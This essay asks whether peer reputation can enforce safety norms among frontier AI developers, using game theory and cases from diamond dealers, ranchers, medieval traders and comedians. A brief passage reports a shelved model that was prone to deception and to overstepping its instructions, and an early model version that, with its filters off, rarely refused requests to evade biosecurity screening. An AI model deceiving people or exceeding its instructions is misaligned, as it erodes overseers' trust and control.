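# Can Reputational Sanctions Among Frontier AI Developers Enforce Safety Norms?

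## The question: promises without a court

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models. Only a handful exist, and they compete for the same customers and researchers. Much of what they do to keep their models from causing harm rests on voluntary promises, most of which nobody can enforce in court.

Reputation might substitute for a court. A developer that skips a safety test might lose the good opinion of its rivals, staff and suppliers, and then the business and hires that depended on it. Stand-up comedians shun joke thieves in roughly this way, and legal scholars have studied comedy and similar trades closely since the 2000s. But a method that protects jokes may do very little to restrain a company that has the best model in the world ready to release.

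### Who the developers are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a fair idea of how few frontier developers there are. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year, and in July 2026 it graded nine. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, counted by its owner's nationality), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), and one is French (Mistral).

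Nine is probably too high a count. The institute started from a public leaderboard of model quality, but it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek on the list even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. The strongest publicly available models in late 2026 all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, presents one new model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later.

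Nine companies can monitor each other, which is a good start for any informal rule. But a firm in Hangzhou may not care what a firm in San Francisco thinks of it.

### Four safety norms

A safety norm is a practice that frontier developers expect of one another to reduce harm. Four of them carry most of the weight.

The most familiar safety norm is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, preferably with outsiders doing some of the testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. SecureBio, which assesses how far models could help someone misuse biology, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, about three weeks before the public did. OpenAI protects the model in two layers. The model itself should refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters should catch what it lets through. With the filters switched off, an early version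 rarely refused when SecureBio's testers asked for help evading biological screening. They reported this, and OpenAI sent back a version that refused every such request. Outside testing led OpenAI to fix a weakness in one layer before release, although versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along.

Developers also publish a system card with each major model, which describes its testing and known risks (some companies call it a model card). These can be quite candid. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions from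 "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day as the model, has sections on biological, chemical and cybersecurity dangers, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and OpenAI's internal use of the model.

A safety framework is a more general document in which a developer states publicly which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set one trigger at the point where a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Past that point, the company promised stronger protection against theft and misuse of the model. The terms of this promise can change. *Published company policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models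 and first proposed such frameworks, lists nine versions of the policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework. Only five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are among the twelve, and none of the index's Chinese companies is.

Developers give up the most by following the last norm, which is to stop if safeguards fall short. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. Saachi Jain,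 OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Jackson gave the company credit but objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

### Where the promises came from

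Most of this began as voluntary promises by the companies. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems before release and to report publicly on their capabilities and limits. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

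There was very little to enforce that promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance, and that nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies kept their commitments to the White House. The Seoul promise did have a deadline, the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

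"Without a court" needs some qualification, because laws have begun to cover these promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what would count as one. The fine is small for companies of this size, and most of the frameworks add to the uncertainty by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development. The European Union's AI Act also creates duties, which developers can meet by signing a code of practice and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own.

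Governments can also step in. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But the order was an export-control directive, issued on stated national security grounds, and did not address whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) inferred that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable one. Until they do, any enforcement of these norms will have to come from the companies themselves and the people and businesses around them.

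### Dog walkers

The terms for this kind of pressure are easiest to learn from an example outside AI. Suppose eight people in a town walk dogs for a living, and all of them accept a limit of four dogs at a time, though no law sets it. This limit is a social norm, a shared rule of conduct that the members of a group, rather than a court, uphold by penalising those who break it.

Then one of them starts taking eight dogs and earns twice as much an hour, while the others stick to four. This is defection, which means breaking a norm or commitment for private gain while others keep to it.

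The other seven think less of him and tell the owners they meet, and some of those owners take their dogs elsewhere. This is a reputational sanction, a loss people impose on someone by thinking or speaking worse of him, together with the dealings he loses as a result. The seven may go further and stop covering his rounds when he is ill, or stop passing him clients they have no room for. This is a refusal to deal, which means declining to work with, hire, buy from or share information with a rule-breaker.

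Finally, the vet, who keeps the walkers' cards on the front desk, throws away the rule-breaker's card. The vet is an intermediary, a party between the producer and the public that can refuse a rule-breaker work or supplies. If most new clients find a walker through the vet, losing that spot may hurt the rule-breaker more than the disapproval of all seven colleagues. For a comedian, the intermediary is the person who books acts for a club. For many AI developers, it is the cloud provider that rents them the computers they train on.

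All of this fails if enough owners want a cheap walk and don't ask how many other dogs are coming.

### Creative trades outside intellectual property law

Much of what scholars know about such pressure among competitors comes from studies of trades in which people could copy each other freely but mostly don't, or do so without being punished.

Normally the law deals with copying. Copyright lets the author of a book, song, film or computer program stop others from reproducing it. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for disclosing how it works. Trade secret law protects valuable confidential information, such as a formula, from theft or breach of confidence. The usual justification for all three is the economic one that fewer people will do original work if others can freely copy it.

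*The Piracy Paradox* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2006) described a large exception, the fashion industry, where designs had little protection and copying was rampant, yet designers kept designing and investors kept investing. Raustiala and Sprigman called the creative fields that copyright does not cover "negative space," and other scholars looked for more of them. By the time *A Theory of IP's Negative Space* (Rosenblatt, 2011) was published, the list included cuisine, magic tricks, stand-up comedy, typefaces, academic science and the pseudonyms of roller derby players.

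These fields get by without much law for different reasons, and the difference matters for AI. Comedians have norms-based protection, meaning control over creative work that rests on a community's norms rather than on copyright, patent or trade secret law. Fashion designers mostly lack even that. Raustiala and Sprigman argue that copying may help the fashion industry, because it makes last season's clothes go out of style sooner and so sells the next season's. A field can therefore thrive outside the law without its members punishing one another, so its success alone is not evidence that peer pressure works.

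Merges (2013) cautions that most of the fields on such lists are fairly small and resemble what the property scholar Robert Ellickson called "close-knit" groups, in which informal norms often work better than formal property rules. Frontier developers only partly fit this description. There are fewer of them than there are comics working in any big city, but the sums at stake are enormous and the companies are based in rival countries.

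Stealing a joke and skipping a safety test also differ in who is harmed. A comedian whose joke has been stolen has a grievance and a reason to act on it. When a developer skips a safety test, the people harmed may be strangers with no standing among the other developers, so someone else has to care enough to punish the developer on their behalf.

### What would count as an answer

The question is whether peers, employees, suppliers, customers, investors and outside testers can make breaking a safety norm do a developer more harm than good. The harm has to come from these groups, so a fine under Senate Bill 53 doesn't count, although it might well prompt discussion among peers.

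Some developers plainly mean well some of the time, and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example. But it is weak evidence about enforcement, because OpenAI made the decision itself. It would be more informative to know whether a rival would have spoken out, a customer cancelled, or an engineer resigned if OpenAI had released the model anyway. A norm has little effect if it binds only the companies already inclined to follow it, and a company's inclinations can change with its finances or its chief executive.

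Sanctions against a developer can also target the company, its leaders or its individual researchers. The company can lose contracts, supplies and job applicants. Its leaders can lose personal standing, which they need to persuade rivals to join their proposals and officials to believe their assurances. A researcher can lose co-authors, invitations and their next job, which is quite likely to be at a competitor because the field has so few employers.

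Sanctions can easily hit the wrong target. Scientists who snub a colleague because her employer cut a test short may be snubbing someone who argued against cutting it. A boycott by a few customers may cost the company some revenue without hurting the reputation of the executive who made the decision. But pressure can also work indirectly. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how they get on with regulators. They do not test this claim themselves, and they publish company scores, which gives them some incentive to believe it. If it is right, a company that ignores its rivals' opinion may still have to worry about the opinion of the researchers it wants to recruit.

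## When the threat of a bad reputation deters

A dog walker who takes eight dogs instead of four earns more immediately, while any punishment comes later. Whether the threat of punishment deters him depends on how severe and how likely it is, and on how much he cares about the future. Game theorists study such choices as repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds.

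### The deterrence condition

Suppose the walker is deciding in spring whether to break the four-dog limit for the coming summer. Five quantities matter:

- G is the one-time gain from the breach, meaning what he earns this summer beyond what he would have earned by keeping to the limit.
- p is the chance that the other walkers detect it.
- q is the chance that they punish him once they know.
- L is his loss in each later summer if they do, for example from clients they no longer send him.
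- d is the weight he puts on the next summer compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a dollar next summer is worth 90 cents to him now.

Impatience, a shortage of cash, or doubt about whether there will be a next summer can make d low. A walker who thinks there is a 40% chance he will leave town in the autumn has a d of at most 0.6, however patient he is.

The losses start next summer. The first is worth d × L to him today, the one after it d² × L, and so on without end. Call the total S:

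S = dL + d²L + d³L + …

Multiplying everything by d gives the same series without its first term:

dS = d²L + d³L + d⁴L + …

Subtracting dS from S leaves only dL, so S × (1 − d) = dL, and S = dL / (1 − d). He suffers these losses only if his colleagues both find out and punish him, which has a probability of p × q. The norm therefore holds if

G ≤ p × q × d × L / (1 − d)

The numbers in this example are invented and in thousands of dollars. The breach earns him 10 (G), the others have an 80% chance of noticing (p = 0.8) and a 90% chance of acting on it if they do (q = 0.9), and punishment costs him 3 every summer afterwards (L). If d is 0.9, the later losses add up to 27. He has a 72% chance of suffering them, so the expected loss is 19.4, nearly twice the gain, and he keeps to four dogs. If d is 0.6, the same losses add up to only 4.5, so the expected loss is 3.2 and he takes eight. His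 colleagues are equally likely to notice and punish the breach in both cases. With these numbers, the norm holds only if d is at least about 0.82.

Something very like this sum appears in a real trade. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied how diamond dealers in New York enforce their deals without going to court. In her account each dealer in effect posts a "reputation bond", equal to the present value of the future profits he would lose by breaking a contract, less whatever he could make up elsewhere. She also borrows a simpler model from the economist Robert Sugden. Two traders each gain b when the other cooperates and pay c to cooperate themselves, and a trader who cheats loses one round of the other's cooperation. Cooperation then lasts only if the chance of another round is greater than c/b, which is the condition above with certain detection, certain punishment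 and a single period of loss. (Bernstein's article has the fraction upside down, which would require a probability greater than 1.)

The formula overstates the threat, partly because it assumes that the other walkers never forgive. If they relent after five summers, the expected loss at d = 0.9 falls from 19.4 to about 8.0, which is less than the gain. They would have to hold out for seven summers for the loss to exceed the gain.

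It also assumes that they never punish an innocent colleague. If false rumours give a walker who keeps to the limit a 40% chance of losing his colleagues' goodwill, breaking the limit only raises that chance to 72%. The extra expected loss is then 8.6, and the norm fails. Punishing on weak evidence can therefore undermine a norm, because people have less reason to follow it if they may be punished anyway.

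### When one breach could end the game

So far the walker will still need his colleagues next summer. But suppose the extra income might let him buy the only fenced field in town, after which clients would come to him whatever anyone said. Let w be the chance that the breach gives him such a permanent lead, and V what the lead is worth to him today. The prize adds to his gain, and punishment now hurts him only if he fails to win it:

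G + w × V ≤ (1 − w) × p × q × d × L / (1 − d)

With d at 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of gaining the lead, the right-hand side is 17.5, and the norm fails if the lead is worth more than about 75. If the chance of escape is one in two, the right-hand side drops to 9.7. The norm then fails even if the lead is worth nothing in itself, because it is so likely that his colleagues will be unable to punish him.

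Patience usually makes reputation a more effective deterrent, but it does not reliably do so among frontier AI developers. A developer that cares a lot about the future also cares a lot about gaining a permanent lead, which some formal models of the AI race include as the prize.

A known last round causes a similar problem. If every walker knows that the town will ban dog walking after 2030, nobody can punish a breach in the final summer, so everyone takes eight dogs that summer. Good behaviour in 2029 then brings no reward in 2030, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. An uncertain end does less harm because it only lowers d.

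Bernstein reports that diamond dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly so that nobody is tempted to cheat on one enormous deal. Their club also suspends members more often than it expels them, because an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing to lose by taking the club to court. A punishment that is too final can leave a group with no further way to influence the violator.

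### Why anyone bothers to punish

The chance of punishment, q, depends on the other walkers. Suppose that a walker who shuns the rule-breaker loses 2, because no one else could cover his rounds when he is ill. Suppose also that the shunning brings 7 in total to the seven walkers who keep the limit, or 1 each, by sending business back to them and discouraging the next breach. The group would gain if any one of them acted, but whoever acted would lose more than he gained, so each waits for someone else to do it.

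This is second-order free riding, or leaving the burden of punishing rule-breakers to others. In the worked example with d at 0.9, the norm collapses once q falls below about 0.46.

Private grievances are one remedy, because people who have suffered from a breach often want to get even and will give something up to do so. In rural Shasta County, California, people with such grievances did most of the enforcing. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, interviewed landowners there, mostly in 1982, about what they did when a neighbour's cattle strayed onto their land. The law made the cattle's owner liable for the damage in some parts of the county and mostly not in others, but residents largely ignored the difference. Nearly all thought owners should be responsible for their animals, and in most years nobody sued over trespassing livestock.

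Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. They also dealt with one another over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, so they could settle a debt over cattle in some other way. One man lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a neighbour's herd and turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred having the neighbour in his debt.

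If the account got too far out of balance, residents escalated. They started with gossip, which helps with free riding because it takes so little effort. One resident deliberately spread word that a rancher had been rude when collecting his cattle, and got an apology. If gossip failed, residents took tougher measures. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and he learned of two people who had shot some. A rancher with a recurring bull problem said he had castrated the bull after a law enforcement official promised to "have deaf ears".

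Frank Ellis (a pseudonym), a large rancher whose cattle roamed widely, didn't care what his neighbours thought. They guessed that he would at least care what other large ranchers thought and complained to the county Cattlemen's Association, but he was indifferent to that too. The association's president attributed this to Ellis having been in the county for only a decade. In the formula, L was close to zero, so a larger p or q would have made no difference. Ellis was also the only large rancher who appeared as a defendant in the local court index for 1975 to 1982.

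Shasta County's norms also relied partly on government. When complaints piled up, one county supervisor would gather the local ranchers and advise them to pressure the offender or risk a stricter liability rule for the whole area. This gave ranchers who had lost nothing a reason to join in.

Interviews are weak evidence of how neighbourly people are, since most of us like to think we are good neighbours. But the court records support the claim that almost nobody sued.

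### Getting everyone else to join in

A grievance gives one person a reason to punish, but if only that person acts, the violator loses just one relationship. L is large only if people with no stake in the quarrel also refuse to deal with him.

One way to get the walkers to shun a rule-breaker is to punish those who deal with him. If they also shun anyone who covers his rounds, each walker has a selfish reason to keep away from him. But shunning the helpers is a burden too, so each walker is again tempted to free-ride by leaving it to the others.

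The diamond trade handles this through an organisation. When Bernstein wrote, the New York Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members, who had to take disputes with one another to its arbitrators. The club keeps a judgment secret if the loser pays promptly. If he hasn't complied after ten working days, the rules call for posting the decision and his photograph in the club rooms, and the news goes to all twenty clubs in a worldwide federation. Each club must enforce the others' judgments as a condition of membership. No individual dealer has to decide whether to start a fight, and a dealer shut out of New York can't simply move his business to Antwerp.

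The club also punishes false accusations. The arbitrators ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of stealing a stone to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

When cheating is too hard to detect, the dealers change the transaction. A broker could tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer writes his terms on an envelope containing the stone and signs across the seal.

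But the club could not ruin every dealer it expelled. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press but really, according to Bernstein, because members objected to the price list he published. Rapaport sued, the two sides settled, and he was soon back in the club and sitting on its board of arbitrators. He had paid his debts and kept his contracts, so other dealers had no commercial reason to avoid him. Bernstein concludes that the trade's norms work only when they capture information that the market values. That is a bad sign for safety norms, because a developer that skips a safety test may still serve its customers well.

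Even the diamond dealers' system has weakened. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that the merchants have come to trust one another less in recent years and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### Reputation at a distance

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded from Spain to Constantinople in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo could save himself a voyage by having an agent sell his goods in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and pocket the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif argued from 1989 onwards that agents stayed honest because a cheat would lose the business of the whole community, not just that of the merchant he had cheated. Greif called this arrangement a coalition.

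Greif's theory addresses free riding by explaining why each merchant would help punish a cheat instead of leaving it to others. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) explain the argument in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, although they reject his history. In Greif's model, an honest agent costs less to hire than a known cheat, so merchants avoid the cheat out of self-interest. An honest agent expects a lot of future business and will behave well for modest pay to keep it. A known cheat expects little future business, so a merchant would have to pay him more to make honesty worth his while. Greif's coalition also let agents cheat a known cheat without damaging their own reputations, which made punishing him profitable.

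Whether the traders behaved like this is disputed. The evidence consists largely of business letters preserved in a synagogue in Old Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples proves that a coalition existed. The traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, and they went into business with Muslims and Christians, whom a Maghribi coalition could hardly have threatened with expulsion. News also travelled slowly. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after his death. The traders also often disbelieved what they heard. One merchant in Palermo entered a partnership despite what people told him about his partner.

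In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts, including for some disputes between merchants and agents. He argued that the question was whether courts could keep a distant agent honest. He counted only four legal disputes about agents in all the secondary sources his critics cited, and none was in a Muslim court.

In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained in a letter that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi elder's money. Greif read this as a community punishing an embezzler. Edwards and Ogilvie answered that the quarrel might have concerned a debt or an inheritance, and that Abun's accusers had gone to court. Greif replied that the word translated as "court" was *majlis*, which can mean any place where people gather. He also cited another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody in those lands would go into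 partnership with him.

Greif has the stronger argument here, since people with no part in the quarrel clearly did turn against Abun. His critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, have also changed their position. Greif notes in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that in 2008 they called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcement, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to rank courts against reputation. The published version of their article, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. Still, a handful of contested letters can't establish that the threat of exclusion by a whole community sustained trade across the Mediterranean. The Maghribi traders are also not a clear example of reputation working alone, because courts were available to them.

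Abun's case also illustrates the risk of punishing someone by mistake. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that Abun cleared his name but afterwards had little success in keeping his associates or gaining new ones.

Reputation may work even if word does not reach everyone. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, re-examined more than 200 of the Maghribi letters and proposed that the traders formed local clusters linked by a few strong ties. Information collects within each cluster and passes along those ties, which takes far less effort than keeping every trader informed about every other. If she is right, a trade can police itself without being small and close-knit. Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, describe American comedians as "intermediate-knit", which is also looser than earlier theory expected of a group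 that polices itself.

### What small numbers help and harm

There are few frontier developers, which ought to make some of this easier. A small group can watch its members more closely and agree on a rule faster. Each punisher also gets a larger share of the benefit. If the town had only three dog walkers, and punishing one of them still brought the others a total of 7, the two who kept to the limit would get 3.5 each. That is more than the 2 that a punisher loses, so either would have a reason to act alone, although each might still hope that the other would go first.

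But punishment also costs more in a small group. A diamond dealer who shuns one of 2,000 colleagues can easily trade with someone else, while a supplier with four customers loses much of its income by dropping one. A single defector also takes a bigger share of the business from everyone who keeps the rule. And if two of three dog walkers break the rule by taking eight dogs, only one is left to object.

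Accusations are less believable, too, because every accuser is a direct competitor who gains if the accused loses clients. Rivals who jointly shut out another may also be breaking competition law. The diamond club also sued Rapaport for price-fixing, and the attention this drew led the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the club itself was restraining trade. The commission later dropped the investigation.

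Members of a small group also don't necessarily need one another. Shasta County's ranchers relied on their neighbours to mend fences and put out fires, but three companies can dominate a market and compete for customers without needing each other's help.

### The six conditions for enforcement

The formula and these cases suggest six conditions that a norm has to meet if peers are to enforce it:

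1. Breaches are visible, so that people who could punish them find out soon and reliably (a high p).
2. The rule is clear enough for members to agree on what breaks it, so that they punish violators and leave everyone else alone.
3. Someone is willing to punish, whether out of grievance, self-interest or duty to an organisation, and does not simply wait for others to do it (a high q).
4. The violator depends on the punishers for something that he would find it costly to lose (a high L).
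5. Future dealings matter enough to outweigh the immediate gain (a high d), and no single breach is likely to put the violator permanently out of reach.
6. Outsiders do not rescue the violator by giving him the custom, supplies or work that his peers refuse him, which would bring L back down.

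## Comedy: how peers detect, judge and punish joke theft

Most of the six conditions hold for an ordinary stand-up comedian in the United States, but fewer hold for a star. The evidence comes mainly from Oliar and Sprigman, two law professors at the University of Virginia. A public quarrel between the comics Joe Rogan and Carlos Mencia prompted their study, according to UVA Magazine's *Fighting Over Punch Lines* (2009).

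They interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone, in long, structured interviews, and promised them anonymity. They picked about half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website. They found the others through a comedians' group on MySpace, again at random, or through personal contacts. The comedians ranged from well known to obscure, but they agreed on the main rules.

Nineteen is still a small sample. The country had perhaps 3,000 working comedians, and Oliar and Sprigman warn that their sample may not be representative. Working comics also have some reason to think well of the system, because it has not driven them out. Those in the sample insisted that joke theft was uncommon, yet the researchers found scores of possible examples. The study did not measure how often comics steal or how often anyone punishes them for it.

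### Why comics don't sue

Copyright covers jokes in principle, but Oliar and Sprigman found no copyright lawsuits between rival comedians. A joke typically sold for $50 to $200, while a copyright lawyer charged roughly $150 to $1,000 an hour. Copyright also protects the wording of a joke and not the idea behind it, so a thief can often avoid liability by rephrasing the joke.

The victim would also have to prove copying. Between March 2004 and November 2006, four comics performed a joke about a wall to keep Mexicans out of the United States, and all four ended by asking who was going to build it. Ari Shaffir was the first on record, but the idea came from the news, and the others could have thought of it themselves.

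In one attempt to organise, comedians formed a guild and hired a lawyer, who advised that copyright would be little use against joke theft. The guild broke up soon afterwards, partly because it could do nothing about the problem. Comedians therefore have no equivalent of the diamond dealers' club and have to enforce their rule themselves.

### From a quiet word to a lost booking

Several comics perform on a typical evening, sometimes eight or ten. They often watch one another, partly out of curiosity and partly to catch anyone stealing from them, their friends or the classics. Few other comics see the acts on cruise ships or at corporate events, and Oliar and Sprigman heard that theft was more common there. This is only hearsay, but one would expect it if being watched deters comics from stealing.

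A comic who thinks someone has taken his joke usually starts by talking to him in private. He points out the similarities, says how long he has been performing the joke and may name people who saw him do it. Sometimes the other comic admits it and drops the joke. A few interviewees realised only when confronted that they had unconsciously taken a bit they thought was their own. Or the two may decide that they both came up with the joke, and agree not to tell it when they share a bill or to tell it in different parts of the country. One may also give it up because the other tells it better or "needs" it more.

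Most disputes end with the confrontation. One comic guessed in a newspaper in 1998 that about 90 percent of those accused agree to remove the joke. The interviewees also described most confrontations as short and civil, and said that a comic would have very few of them in a career.

If talking fails, the victim bad-mouths the thief. This hurts partly because comics care what other comics think. Robin Williams, who faced accusations for years, told Playboy in 1992 that he had sometimes used other people's lines by accident, and that he now stayed away from comedy clubs because he was tired of the looks he got. Less famous comics also lose work, since they get jobs on the road through one another's recommendations.

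The victim and his friends may also refuse to appear on the same bill as the thief. This does the thief little harm unless the club's booker would rather lose him than them. Bookers sometimes won't hire a thief even when nobody has threatened to stay away. Many bookers used to be comics, and since there is little money in booking comedy, interviewees thought most did it for love of the craft. One interviewee described a known thief trying to get the middle spot at the Funny Bone, a club in Omaha. The club's booking agent has probably heard about him and won't take his calls, so he ends up performing in bars that host comedy one night and karaoke the next.

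Bookers therefore solve much of the free-rider problem. A few people control the stages and can do most of the damage to a joke thief, so the victim doesn't have to persuade 3,000 comedians to shun the thief. In Akron, Ohio, a comic found that someone had performed ten minutes of his act word for word at a club he had played six months earlier. He told the owner, then went on stage, told the audience and performed the same ten minutes himself. The other man lost his job and never worked at that club again.

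Violence is rare. None of the interviewees had taken part in or seen any, though many had heard stories. George Lopez boasted on the radio in 2005 that he had slammed Mencia against a wall and punched him for stealing his material. Mencia confirmed the punch but denied the theft. Oliar and Sprigman found no sign that Mencia or any other comic attacked over alleged joke theft had gone to the police, and some of their interviewees somewhat approved of the violence.

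### Rules that a bystander can apply

If one comic thinks of the premise of a joke and another supplies the punchline, copyright law makes them joint owners. Among comics, the one with the premise owns the joke and the other gets no share, unless they agree otherwise. A comic who buys a joke owns it completely, and the writer may not even tell people that he wrote it. If two comics have been doing a similar joke, the first to perform it on television usually gets to keep it, and ownership never expires.

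These rules are crude because people outside the quarrel have to apply them. If comics could share a joke or license it to several people, a listener who heard two comics tell it would not know whether one had stolen it, both had written it, or one had given the other permission. Oliar and Sprigman think the listener would probably do nothing rather than investigate. If every joke has one owner, outsiders know something is wrong when two comics tell it, so they can enforce the rule, though it is hard on whoever wrote the punchline.

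Smith (2009), in *Does Equity Pass the Laugh Test?*, finds this simplicity a little surprising, because members of a close-knit group usually share enough background knowledge to manage subtle rules. He notes that comics are more loosely connected and police one another in clubs all over the country, so at least the ownership rules have to be simple. Comics still need expertise for other questions, such as how lenient to be with a beginner and whether a bit is original enough for anyone to own.

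Deciding how similar two jokes must be to count as theft is harder. One interviewee said anyone could joke about people having sex in a church, but a joke in which a priest catches them belongs to whoever thought of it. Lopez, who had punched Mencia over stolen jokes, joked in 2008 that a Mexican vice-president would protect a black or female president from assassination. Dave Chappelle had performed a very similar joke in 2000. Oliar and Sprigman do not say whether Lopez stole it, and they worry that vague limits discourage comics from using anything that might look borrowed. Smith replies that the limits may be clearer to comics than to lawyers, just as academics understand plagiarism better than they can easily explain.

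Later research makes this less reassuring. Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?* (2018) quotes a study by Patrick Reilly in the *American Sociological Review*. Reilly found that comics who seem motivated by external rewards, have behaved badly in the past or are weak on stage are vulnerable to accusations even in borderline cases. Comics their peers regard as authentic get more benefit of the doubt. Tushnet (2012) had already asked whether this kind of justice depends on who the victim and the thief are, and Reilly found that it does, at least for the accused.

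An accused comic has no neutral judge and no right of appeal. One interviewee said he lost a great deal of respect among other comics because of a single well-publicised accusation, although he had a tape of himself performing the joke before his supposed victim did.

### Rogan and Mencia

In February 2007, Joe Rogan was finishing his act at the Comedy Store, one of the most important clubs in Los Angeles, when he saw Carlos Mencia in the audience and insulted him. Mencia, who had his own show on Comedy Central, went on stage to defend himself, and Rogan went through the jokes he said Mencia had stolen. Shaffir claimed that Mencia had started telling the border-wall joke only after hearing Shaffir tell it while opening for him. Mencia denied stealing anything and said Rogan was jealous of his success. Several other comics joined in, mostly on Rogan's side.

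Clips about the feud had more than two million views by September 2008. Oliar and Sprigman cite the incident as an example of a comic accepting personal losses to enforce other people's rights, which second-order free riding would make unlikely. But Rogan also got a lot of attention for it, so it may not have been pure sacrifice.

Other comics often had mixed feelings. Pauly Shore, a comedian whose mother co-founded the club, said Rogan was completely right about the stealing but that people should generally keep such things to themselves. SHECKYmagazine, a comedy blog, said actions like Rogan's would keep comics more honest, but it warned against involving the media and preferred that the victim deal with the offender one on one. Comics tend to see punishment as more legitimate when it is personal and stays within the trade. A private talk also leaves room for an innocent explanation, which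 is hard to offer during a shouting match on video.

Still, Mencia had a television audience, and a quiet word among comics would not have reached it.

### Who gets away with it

Many interviewees said enforcement was unlikely to work if the thief was more popular than his victim. Refusing to share a bill with him is a weak threat in that case, because the club would rather lose the accuser. Some club owners care more about a full house than about who wrote the jokes. Comedian Earl Burks complained as early as 1991 that comedy was all about money and that promoters didn't mind stolen material.

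The audience rarely makes up for this. Some interviewees thought audiences didn't care about originality, since people come to drink and laugh. Others estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the audience were enthusiasts who did care and might stop coming to see a thief. If enough of them stayed away, he would become less attractive to clubs. Enthusiasts also talk online, where casual fans may see what they say. But most comics in 2008 did not expect audience pressure to play any part in enforcement.

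Oliar and Sprigman add that sanctions may also fail against comics who are just starting out, are about to retire or dislike other people anyway. A comic about to retire has few future bookings to lose, and one who dislikes people doesn't mind what his peers think, just as the rancher Frank Ellis didn't. Comics tend to be gentler with beginners, who are still finding their own style and perform to small crowds.

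Williams is a mixed case. Some comics who confronted him got a cheque for whatever he thought the joke was worth. Most interviewees objected to his stealing first and paying later, though many admitted that they would cash the cheque. Oliar and Sprigman take his avoidance of clubs as a sign that punishment can be too severe and last too long. But while other comics could make him miserable in a club, they could do little to his career. He was also a film star and won three Grammy awards for comedy albums.

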